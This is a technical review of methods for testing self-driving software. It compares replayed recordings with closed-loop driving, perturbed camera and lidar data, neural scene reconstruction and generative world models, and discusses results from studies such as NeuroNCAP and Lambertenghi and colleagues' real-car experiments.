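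A good lane-keeping network steers the car back when it drifts from the centre of its lane. Suppose it corrects by k degrees for every metre the car is off centre, and a perturbation adds a constant error of b degrees. The car then settles where the two cancel, b/k metres from the centre. With b = 0.5 and k = 1, that is half a metre. If the perturbation also weakens the correction to k = 0.25, the car settles 2 metres off centre, probably outside its lane. The replay shows an error of half a degree in both cases, because a careful driver keeps the car near the centre and the recording has hardly any frames in which the correction matters.

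Other road users in a recording don't react to the software either. If the car braked, a driver behind it would brake too, but the recorded driver keeps going. *DriveE2E* (2025) acknowledges the same limitation in its simulator, where the tested car can move freely but other road users repeat their recorded paths.

### What replay still does well

A tester can check without feedback whether a detector recognises a pedestrian in a particular frame. A replay of a whole drive is also nearly accurate until the software would first have acted differently, and for a short time afterwards. In the braking example, the viewpoint is only 10 centimetres off after 0.2 seconds. A late first detection is therefore good evidence of a weakness, but the software's behaviour two seconds later is not.

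Replay is also cheap and repeatable, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes in a survey of evaluation methods. From a single 128-second drive, Lambertenghi and colleagues produced 205 altered copies, or more than seven hours of camera video on which the software could fail without hurting anyone.

Replay is particularly useful for comparing software versions because each version receives the same images. Suppose an old version misses a pedestrian in 40 of 1,000 clips and a new version in 32. An engineer can compare the results clip by clip and see that the update fixed ten misses and introduced two new ones. On the road, traffic and light would differ between the two tests, and a difference of eight misses could easily be due to chance.

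### Offline and online tests in simulators

Software researchers usually call open-loop tests offline and closed-loop tests online. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues compared the two for three steering networks from the Udacity competition, including Chauffeur, which Tian and colleagues had tested with DeepTest.

The comparison used 90 scenarios generated in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. In offline tests, each network received images from a drive along the correct path and passed if its average steering error was below 2.5°. In online tests, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of its lane's centre.

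| Network | Failed online | Failed online but passed offline | Passed online but failed offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 of 90 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 of 90 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 of 90 | 53 | 1 |

The two tests disagreed in 45.5 percent of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3 percent for Chauffeur and 60 percent for Komanda, almost always because the offline test was too optimistic. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° on every image, but the small errors accumulated and the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

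Part of the disagreement comes from the 2.5° limit. Ul Haq and colleagues based it on a car that drifts one metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, which is correct if the car's heading is off by 2.5° the whole time. If its front wheels are off by 2.5°, the formula above gives a drift of about 4 metres, so the offline limit may have been too high. Ul Haq and colleagues report that many disagreements remained when they halved the limit.

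They also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, under which an offline result could replace an online one. This would have saved a lot of time, since a single simulation could take half an hour. After more than 700 scenarios, they had no rule that predicted whether the two results would agree with more than 71 percent accuracy.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, reached a more favourable conclusion about offline tests. They repeated an earlier, 50-scenario version of the experiment, reported in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They objected that averaging the error over the whole drive can hide a large error just before the car leaves its lane. The reference steering angles were also unreliable because they came from an autopilot that had followed a different path from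 the network's.

Stocco and colleagues therefore examined only the images just before each failure. For each image, they used the steering angle of the most similar training image as the correct answer. Offline errors then matched online failures in most cases, both in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car.

The two findings are compatible. The images just before a failure are recorded after the network has steered the car off course. A tester can collect them only by letting the network drive, and a recording of good human driving contains few like them. The replication shows that the errors are visible in individual images, but it doesn't show that a tester could have found them by replaying a human's drive.

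How testers score an offline run also matters. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for systems that plan a car's path. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path did not predict how well a system drove in a closed-loop simulator. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 for seven systems, but the values in its own table give about −0.14. Both are too weak to be useful. One reason for the weak correlation is that a planner can pass a parked car safely on a different path from the human's. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites this as a general weakness of open-loop scores.

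Scores from NAVSIM did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 for eight systems. NAVSIM checks whether the planned path would lead to a collision or leave the road, and measures how much progress the car would make. But SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight and came fifth in the closed-loop test, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its driving too slowly.

### Thirty-two perturbations in two simulators

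In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) tested image perturbations on stored images and in closed-loop simulations. They catalogued 38 categories of perturbation from the research literature and kept 32, discarding, among others, rotations that could turn the road upside down. They increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum severity, and divided the range into five steps.

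The study tested two driver-assistance systems. SegFormer, which assigns a class to every pixel, processed stored images of computer-generated street scenes. Its score was the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and true areas for each class. DAVE-2, a small network that sets the steering and throttle, drove in the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators. Each perturbation was applied in 50 drives per simulator, one for each combination of ten roads and five severities.

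| Perturbation | SegFormer, average IoU | DAVE-2, drives completed in Udacity | DAVE-2, drives completed in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |

Impulse noise severely impaired SegFormer but hardly affected DAVE-2's driving, whereas snow had the opposite effect in Udacity. These results show that a perturbation's effect on one perception system is a poor predictor of its effect on another. They do not isolate the effect of feedback, because SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks with different tasks.

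The two simulators also gave different results, even though DAVE-2 drove in both. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco suggest this is because Udacity models wheel friction, while Donkey Car moves the vehicle by a simpler rule. They also trained DAVE-2 separately for each simulator, so the networks differed too. These results alone don't show which simulator better predicts the behaviour of a real car.

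### From the recording to the street

For the 2026 study, Lambertenghi and colleagues used the Volkswagen Passat described at the start and applied 72 perturbations, 41 to camera images and 31 to lidar. The paper's results section counts camera perturbations out of 42, but its list and its table both contain 41, which is also the number needed to reach 72. With five severities for the camera and three for lidar, there were 298 combinations. The study had three stages:

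1. **Recording.** They altered the 128-second recording and ran the software on it offline.
2. **Replay on the car's hardware.** They played recorded data through the car's own computers and measured how long each perturbation took.
3. **Live driving.** They altered the sensor data while the software drove the car.

They tested two systems separately. The camera system is the end-to-end steering network mentioned at the start, a version of DAVE-2 without throttle control. The lidar system, Autoware Mini, removes the ground points and groups the rest into clusters using geometry instead of a trained network. It then draws a box around each cluster and plans a path around the boxes.

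The offline measure for the camera was the mean squared error

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)²,

where θᵢ is the network's steering command for original image i and θ′ᵢ its command for the altered copy. They also recorded the largest single deviation. For lidar, they measured what share of the original boxes the system still found and how far those boxes had moved. As with Hologram, the reference is the system's own output on the original data, so a mistake that occurs in both versions doesn't count.

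On the street, a run could fail in five ways: an erratic start, too little steering in a curve, too much steering, leaving the road on a straight section, or a collision with an obstacle such as a parked car. In an erratic start, the steering jumped about so much that the run could not begin. For other runs, Lambertenghi and colleagues measured cross-track error, the car's sideways distance from where it normally drove. For the camera system, they also measured jitter, the average change between consecutive steering commands.

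They started each live test at the highest severity, 5, and tried lower ones only if the car failed. This reduced the number of live runs to 119, but it assumes that a system that copes with severity 5 will cope with all lower levels, which is doubtful for some perturbations. When they drew artificial outlines over the picture, for example, the offline error was larger at low severities than at high ones. The car passed at severity 5, so they never ran live tests at the levels that had caused the larger errors.

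### The time limit for live perturbations

A live perturbation must finish before the next frame arrives. The recording has 30 images and five lidar scans per second, so the limits were 33 milliseconds for the camera and 200 for lidar. Artificial fog took an average of 288 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 20 km/h travels 1.6 metres. If the car had then left the road, the delay, rather than the fog, might have been the cause.

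Five camera perturbations were too slow:

| Perturbation | Average time per image |
|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 290 ms |
| Fog | 288 ms |
| Phase scrambling | 124 ms |
| Poisson noise | 48 ms |
| Rain | 40 ms |

The live camera tests therefore included neither artificial fog nor artificial rain, two of the conditions of most interest for road safety. This is a limitation of these particular programs, and a faster fog program could make live fog tests possible.

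Simulating weather for lidar was often slower still. Two snow models took 22 and 36 seconds per scan. A third is listed in the text as fast enough, but its average time in the table is 874 milliseconds. Lambertenghi and colleagues wrote simpler versions that keep a point at distance d with probability e^(−αd), the same exponential used in the haze formula. These took about 2 milliseconds.

The faster versions had different effects from the models they replaced. With the fast fog, the system kept 77 percent of its original boxes on average, compared with 88 and 95 percent for the two slower fog models. In live driving, the fast fog caused a collision at every severity. The paper calls the fast versions more effective, but this means only that they disrupted the system more. Without measurements in real fog, nobody knows which version is more realistic.

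### How well offline errors predicted failures

Lambertenghi and colleagues ranked the combinations of perturbation and severity by their offline effect and again by their effect on the street. They then correlated the two rankings and compared the five worst combinations in each.

| Offline measure | Live measure | Rank correlation | Shared among the five worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: steering error (MSE) | Failure rate | 0.56 | None |
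| Camera: largest steering deviation | Jitter | 0.48 | One |
| Lidar: lost boxes | Failure rate | 0.40 | Two |
| Lidar: displaced boxes | Cross-track error | 0.17 | One |

With a correlation of 0.56, the offline test is a useful rough guide but can't produce a reliable ranking. For displaced lidar boxes, the correlation is weak enough that it could be due to chance.

The complete lack of overlap for camera failures is weaker evidence than it looks. The number of live runs works out to about one per combination, so nearly every combination must have had a failure rate of 0 or 100 percent. More than 30 camera combinations failed, and they all tie for worst. The four perturbations with the highest offline error, including artificial snowflakes and false colours, all made the car fail at severities 3 to 5. If none of them is among the five worst on the street, that is probably because of how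 ties were broken or which runs were counted as valid.

Individual perturbations are better evidence of the gap:

| Camera perturbation | Average offline MSE | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision at severity 5, after 96% of the route |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | Too much steering at severity 5, after 72% of the route |
| Frosted-glass blur | 0.23 | Too much steering at severities 3 to 5 |
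| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Too much steering at severities 3 to 5 |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.65 | Completed at severity 5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed at severity 5 |

A high-pass filter keeps sharp changes in brightness, such as outlines, and removes gradual ones. It barely changed the steering commands on recordings, but the car crashed when driving with the filter at full strength. Artificial raindrops produced eight times the average error on recordings, but the car completed the route.

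One likely reason is that squaring an error removes its sign. Suppose one perturbation turns the front wheels 1° too far to the left for three seconds, while another turns them 1° to the left and right in alternate frames. Both have the same MSE, but the first moves the car almost 0.9 metres sideways and the second hardly moves it. The run with histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness levels of a picture, fits this explanation. It had the highest jitter of the successful camera runs, yet the car reached the end of the route. Testers could detect some of the difference offline by also reporting the average signed error, though this wouldn't show whether the network can steer back.

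Chance may also explain some of the contrasts. The high-pass filter caused one collision near the end of one run, and the car passed at severity 4. A slightly different starting position might have changed the result. The results for frosted-glass blur are stronger evidence because the car failed in the same way at three severities.

The lidar system's offline results also differed from its driving results. With impulse noise, it still found 96 percent of its original boxes offline, but the car failed at all three severities. When a different perturbation thinned out the points, the system found only 74 percent of its boxes, yet the car completed the route. During live runs, the detector sometimes lost parked vehicles for a few scans and then found them again. It found at least 94 percent of nearby vehicles on average in successful runs, but that average doesn't show whether the misses came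 in a row. The car travels 1.1 metres between scans, so a few consecutive misses can matter a great deal.

### One street at 20 km/h

Failures also clustered at certain places on the route. In the middle, perturbations from five of the six camera groups made the car steer too far at about the same spot. The road was therefore part of the cause, and a test on a straighter street might have found far fewer failures.

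Lambertenghi and colleagues used only one street, which is 450 metres long and has three curves and parked cars but no lane markings, junctions or pedestrian crossings. They trained the camera network on this street in autumn and tested it there in winter. They used only one car, always at 20 km/h. At 50 km/h, the same steering error would cause more than six times as much sideways drift in the same time, because the drift grows with the square of the speed.

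The study's largest gap is that it doesn't test camera-based object detection. Its camera network steers without detecting objects, and only the lidar system reports them. The study doesn't show whether a detector that misses a pedestrian in a blurred recording would also miss her on the road, or whether the car would brake too late. A tracker might keep track of her through the missed detections, or the car might approach slowly enough to give the detector more time. The lidar results suggest that the number of lost objects would also be an imperfect guide to the car's behavior with a camera detector, but the lidar system uses a clustering program, which may fail differently from a neural network.

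### Training on perturbed images

Lambertenghi and colleagues also used the perturbations to improve the camera network. They made one altered copy of each of its roughly 292,000 training images, with a randomly chosen perturbation and severity, and fine-tuned the network on the originals and copies together. They then drove the full street three times with each version of the network in each of five real conditions:

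| Condition | Original network, runs completed | Fine-tuned network, runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun and glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the original network completed one run out of 12 and the fine-tuned network completed all 12. This difference is too large to be chance, and it is the study's strongest evidence that artificial perturbations are useful even when they look unrealistic. The fine-tuned network kept closer to its normal path in ordinary conditions as well.

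Perturbing the input on a moving car restores the feedback that recordings lack, but does not make the perturbation realistic. The original network completed its route with artificial raindrops at the highest severity, though it failed in all three runs with real ones. The routes were not identical, since the test with artificial raindrops left out the first 70 metres of the street. Even so, an engineer who relied on that test would have concluded that the network could cope with rain on the windscreen.

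Twelve successes are also too few to show that the fine-tuned network is reliable. A network that failed in 22 percent of such runs would still complete 12 in a row about 5 percent of the time. The fine-tuned network's training pictures included artificial raindrops and glare, so rain and glare don't test how it handles a new kind of disturbance. Mud and wet roads come closer to such a test, although the perturbations also included splatter patterns.

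The simulator study by Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco also found large gains from training on perturbed images. DAVE-2's success rate rose from 14 to 57 percent in simulated fog and from 42 to 78 percent in rain. It also rose from 64 to 78 percent in clear weather, probably in part because the extra training images came from new roads. A control network trained on unaltered images from those roads would have shown how much of the improvement came from the perturbations. On the Passat, new roads cannot explain the improvement because the extra images were copies from the same drives.

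## Rebuilding recorded drives so that they can respond

Lambertenghi and colleagues restored the missing feedback by driving a real car, which confined them to one street. Another way to restore it is to turn a recording into a three-dimensional scene. A program then draws what the cameras would have recorded from positions the car never occupied, so if the software brakes or steers, the next image shows the result.

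### From recorded pictures to a scene

One common method is the neural radiance field, or NeRF. It is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour c and a density σ, which is close to zero in air and high inside solid objects. To draw a pixel, the program follows its line of sight into the scene, samples points along it, and adds up their colours:

C = Σ Tᵢ × αᵢ × cᵢ, with αᵢ = 1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ).

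Here δᵢ is the spacing between samples, αᵢ is the opacity of sample i, and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past all the nearer samples. Training compares each drawn pixel with the recorded one and adjusts the network until they match.

Suppose a line of sight meets a dark coat with a brightness of 60 and then a wall with a brightness of 200. If the network has learned an opacity of 0.9 for the coat, the pixel has a brightness of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 200 = 74. If the coat appeared in too few frames and the network learned an opacity of 0.5 instead, the pixel has a brightness of 130, and the wall is visible through the person.

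Gaussian splatting, the main alternative, is usually faster. It replaces the network with a very large number of soft-edged coloured blobs and blends them in much the same way.

Pictures taken along a street leave some distances uncertain, especially for things straight ahead, which barely shift as the car approaches. Lidar measures distances directly, so training can also use it to correct surfaces that are in the wrong place. Some programs also produce artificial lidar scans. *SplatAD* (2024) does this up to 18 times faster than the NeRF-based program NeuRAD, with similar accuracy.

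The program must also account for the time a sensor takes to record. Many cameras read their rows one after another, and a lidar records as it sweeps round. *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of a moving lidar that records the same car twice, once at each end of its sweep. *SplatAD* found that modelling this delay is important for thin structures and edges, such as the poles and outlines that matter in person detection.

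If the program treated the whole scene as still, a car that moved during the recording would appear as a smear. The program therefore uses a 3D box around each moving object in each frame to learn a model of that object separate from the background. An engineer can then delete the car, park it elsewhere or give it a new path. *DecoupleGS* (2026) removes the recorded vehicles and inserts others from a collection of scanned cars.

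This works best for rigid objects such as cars. Pedestrians change shape as they walk, and many of these programs render them poorly.

A reconstruction also contains the distance to every surface, so a tester can add haze that thickens with distance, without needing stereo cameras.

### Returning the picture to the driving software

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, describe a loop of four steps:

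1. The renderer draws the camera pictures for the car's current position.
2. The driving software plans a path from them.
3. A controller converts the path into a steering angle δ and an acceleration a.
4. A simple vehicle model moves the car, and the loop starts again.

The vehicle model treats the car as a bicycle with wheelbase L. If x and y are its position, θ its heading and v its speed, then

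dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = v tan δ / L, dv/dt = a.

For small headings, these equations give the same sideways drift as the earlier formula for a steering error, and here the drift moves the camera.

However, only the test car responds. The other vehicle in NeuroNCAP follows a fixed path. Other road users repeat the recording in DriveE2E and in *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance software openpilot and uses the simulator AlpaSim.

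### NeuroNCAP's collision tests

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, tests whether a car can avoid a crash that will happen unless it acts. Ljungbergh and colleagues, several of them at the Swedish driving-software company Zenseact, built similar tests from 14 nuScenes drives.

They removed the moving vehicles from each scene, then put one back on a collision course with the test car. The two would collide in about four seconds if the test car kept its speed and steering. The added vehicle was stationary in the test car's lane, driving towards the test car, or crossing from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the added vehicle's position, heading and speed.

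A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score is

4 × max(0, 1 − vᵢ/vᵣ),

where vᵢ is the relative speed at impact and vᵣ is what it would have been without any reaction. A car that reduces a 20 m/s impact to 15 m/s scores 1.

The tested models, UniAD and VAD, turn camera images into a planned path and also output the objects they detect. UniAD normally applies a correction that pushes its path away from those objects. Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD with and without this step, and added a similar one to VAD. For comparison, they wrote a rule that uses the same detections but can only brake, which it does whenever an object is within two seconds' travel and two metres of the car's centre line.

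| Driving software | Collisions, stationary | Collisions, oncoming | Collisions, side | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 0.73 |
| UniAD, corrected | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 1.84 |
| VAD, no correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 0.66 |
| VAD, corrected | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 2.75 |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 2.65 |

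The planned paths had looked safe on the original recordings of the same 14 drives. UniAD's paths led to a collision within three seconds in 0.21 percent of cases and VAD's in 0.11 percent, and after three seconds the paths were about a metre from the human driver's.

The contrast doesn't measure the effect of feedback alone, because the recordings contain ordinary driving and the edited scenes contain imminent crashes. A tester could separate the effect of feedback from that of the edits by also letting the software drive through the unedited scenes. Some of the failures probably didn't depend on feedback. If UniAD plans a path through a parked car in the first rendered frame, an open-loop test on that frame would reveal it.

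Poor rendering is unlikely to explain most of the crashes with stationary vehicles, since the braking rule avoided over 90 percent of them using the same detections. The evidence is weaker for side collisions, where VAD detected the crossing vehicle in only 64 percent of cases at 15 to 25 metres, partly because its range to the side is only 15 metres. Both models also often mispredicted where that vehicle would be three seconds later.

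UniAD and VAD are now old, though *DecoupleGS* still used them in 2026. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports that a newer model scored 2.38 against oncoming vehicles, compared with 1.44 for the corrected VAD.

### The control experiment

Before adding fog or a badly parked van to a reconstruction, a tester needs to know how the reconstruction itself affects the perception system. The control is simple:

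1. Keep some recorded frames out of the renderer's training.
2. Render those same views without changing anything in the scene.
3. Run the perception system on the real and rendered frames.
4. Compare the detections object by object.

Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, did this on 111 nuScenes scenes with NeuRAD, the renderer that NeuroNCAP also uses. They tested three camera-based detectors. Besides average precision, they measured the agreement between each detector's results on real and rendered frames, scoring each set of detections against the other. Identical results would score 100.

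| Detector | Precision, real | Precision, rendered | Relative loss | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 |

These losses occurred without any added weather, but they are as large as those many detectors suffer in artificial bad weather. Lindström and colleagues also used favourable scenes. They left out night and heavy rain, two of the conditions that testers most want to study, because no renderer for driving scenes could then handle lens flare or water spray.

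NeuroNCAP's own check was more reassuring. UniAD's detection score was 0.490 on the recordings and 0.489 on the renderings, while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. But Ljungbergh and colleagues used a larger version of NeuRAD, excluded pedestrians, counted only objects within 30 metres, and probably included frames used to train the renderer. The gap between scores on recordings and renderings depends on the detector, the renderer and the scenes, so each tester has to measure it for their own setup.

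The invented counts below show how the control changes the interpretation of a fog test. The tester adds the same fog to a recording and to its reconstruction, then counts how many of 1,000 cars the detector misses.

| | No fog | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 20 | 60 |
| Reconstruction | 80 | 130 |

The foggy reconstruction produces 110 more misses than the original recording. The control shows that the renderer causes 60 of these, which leaves 50 due to the fog. That is close to the 40 that fog adds to the recording, so the reconstruction gives a fair idea of the fog's effect.

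If the foggy reconstruction had only 90 misses, the fog would seem to add just 10. The renderer would then have masked most of the fog's effect, perhaps by poorly rendering the same cars that the fog would have hidden.

Equal numbers of misses can also be misleading. If a renderer hides 30 cars that were detected in the original video and shows 30 missed cars clearly enough to be detected, the total stays the same. Comparing the detections car by car reveals both errors.

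Lindström and colleagues tried to make the detectors less sensitive to rendering. Training FCOS3D with extra blur, noise and similar changes did not help on rendered images, which suggests that a renderer's errors differ from ordinary blur. It worked better to train on real images that another program had altered to look rendered. FCOS3D's precision then rose from 13.5 to 24.5 on rendered images and stayed about the same on real ones. PETR's precision rose from 20.2 to 26.1 on rendered images but fell from 38.6 to 31.4 on real ones.

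This remedy means testing a retrained detector instead of the one in the car, so the test result applies to the road only if the developer installs the retrained version.

### Away from the recorded path

The control compares views that the car recorded. Once the car leaves its recorded path, the renderer has less recorded data to use, and there is no real image to compare with its output.

Lindström and colleagues therefore moved the virtual car sideways, adjusted the expected positions of the objects, and compared the detections with those from the real, unshifted frames. They used the detectors that they had retrained on the imitation renderings:

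| Sideways shift | FCOS3D, agreement | PETR, agreement | BEVFormer, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 61.6 | 71.3 | 77.4 |
| 1 m | 42.6 | 63.5 | 68.3 |
| 2 m | 39.7 | 53.8 | 59.5 |

The renderer causes only part of the decline. A sideways move can hide one car behind another, as it would with a real camera. The view may also be unfamiliar to the network. When the virtual car straddled the edge of the road, a network that maps lanes and road borders still placed it inside the border, probably because its training data had few examples of a car in that position. Adding rotated views to the training data considerably improved the network's results on such views, with the same renderer.

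A small steering error can carry the car almost a metre off its recorded path within seconds, and the rendered images get worse as the car moves away from that path. Image quality therefore drops just as the software starts to fail. The worse images may then cause further steering errors that carry the car even farther off the path, so a crash at the end of such a run could have started with a small rendering error.

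Testers can limit how far the car may stray from the recorded path. Lindström and colleagues found that a measure called FID was a good indicator of how consistent a detector's results would be. FID compares the general statistics of two sets of pictures, so it doesn't need a real picture of each rendered view. Higher values mean less realistic pictures, and FID rose from 52 on the recorded path to 96 at a shift of 2 metres. For a more direct check, testers could drive the street again in the next lane and compare that recording with renderings from the same positions, at least for buildings, signs and other things that had not moved.

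Another option is to stay close to the recorded path. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests planners on a limited set of synthetic views instead of rendering a new one after every action. Its scores correlated strongly with closed-loop results from the simulator nuPlan, whereas ordinary open-loop scores barely correlated with them. But nuPlan simulates object positions and produces no camera images, so this correlation can't show that a detector would respond to the synthetic views as it would to real images.

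### What developers had by 2026

Reconstruction had become much faster by 2026. NVIDIA's standard program, NuRec, needs about 75 minutes per scene, while *Instant NuRec* (2026) builds the scene in a single pass through a neural network. In NVIDIA's own comparison, over 140 scenes with six trials each, five versions of driving software ranked in the same order with both programs. This shows that the faster program can replace the slower one, but the ranking might still not hold on a road, because both programs could share errors that favour the same software.

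*Cam2Sim* (2026) converts recorded drives into scenes for the simulator CARLA and renders the images with Gaussian splatting. It compares the driving software's behaviour in simulation with its behaviour on a real urban drive, and reports a closer match with these scenes than with CARLA alone.

Companies have also turned to generative world models, networks trained on large amounts of video to produce the next frames of a drive. These models can generate things that the car never recorded. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, released GAIA-3 in December 2025 (James, 2025, *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*). Waymo (2026) announced a model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, and NVIDIA described its own in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026).

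| Model | What a tester can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-3 | Path of the test car, camera arrangement, appearance of the scene | The rest of the recorded drive, if only the path changes |
| Waymo World Model | Path, road layout, traffic signals, other road users, weather, time of day | In Waymo's examples, the scene whose weather or light changes |
| OmniDreams | Driving actions; weather, light and time of day through a text description | Map of lanes and signs, paths of other road users |

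The entry for what GAIA-3 keeps fixed comes from a survey, *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026). The earlier GAIA-2 let users control the test car's motion, other road users, the surroundings and the road layout, according to Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025).

Waymo claims that its model stays realistic on routes where Gaussian splats break down, and that it can turn ordinary dashcam video into matching camera and lidar data. Waymo supports these claims with demonstration videos, but The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

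Wayve says that early studies with GAIA-3 closely matched real driving and that it rejected a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. James gives no figures to support either claim. A fivefold reduction could mean a drop from 50 to 10 percent or from 5 to 1 percent, which are very different levels of reliability. DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project by Wayve and the University of Warwick to validate such models, may produce better evidence.

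NVIDIA published more detailed checks for a related model in *Cosmos 3* (2026). Trained annotators rated the quality of generated driving video from 1 to 3, and the model's two versions averaged 2.86 and 2.82. NVIDIA also checked whether lanes and road users were in the right places, and used another AI model to judge the weather and time of day. These are the company's own tests, and a detector may respond differently to a generated video than to a real one, even if the generated video convinces people.

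Stanford HAI's policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model meant for safety-critical use.

### When the generated detail is wrong

If a tester turns a sunny recording into a snowy one and the detector no longer finds a pedestrian, the tester can attribute the miss to the snow only if the pedestrian otherwise looks the same in both versions. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* represents road users to its video model as boxes and gives the model one real image to start from. A box specifies a pedestrian's position and size but not their clothing, so anyone who first appears later in the drive may be dressed differently in each version.

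The model can also generate video that doesn't match the labels. *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025) describes an earlier NVIDIA model that could redraw the same drive at night or in heavy rain. In one example, traffic cones force the car into the opposite lane. When the model received only lidar data, it drew the cones but got the lane markings wrong. Adding a map improved the markings. If a test took its ground truth from the map, a detector that correctly reported the wrongly drawn markings would fail.

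Errors of this kind create false failures, but a generative model may also conceal real ones. NVIDIA labelled the training video for OmniDreams automatically and discarded clips with very uncertain labels. People who are hard to see may therefore be scarce in the training data, and the model could learn to draw a clearly visible person in every box, even in thick fog. NVIDIA also removed clips with visual defects such as colour fringes from the lens, so testers who want to study camera faults have to add them to the generated video afterwards.

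The control experiment also works here, except that the tester first regenerates the drive several times in its original weather, because each version may differ. If the detector misses a pedestrian in three of ten sunny versions and four of ten foggy ones, the fog probably made little difference. The engineer should then look at what the model generated in the three sunny versions where the detector missed the pedestrian before changing the detector.
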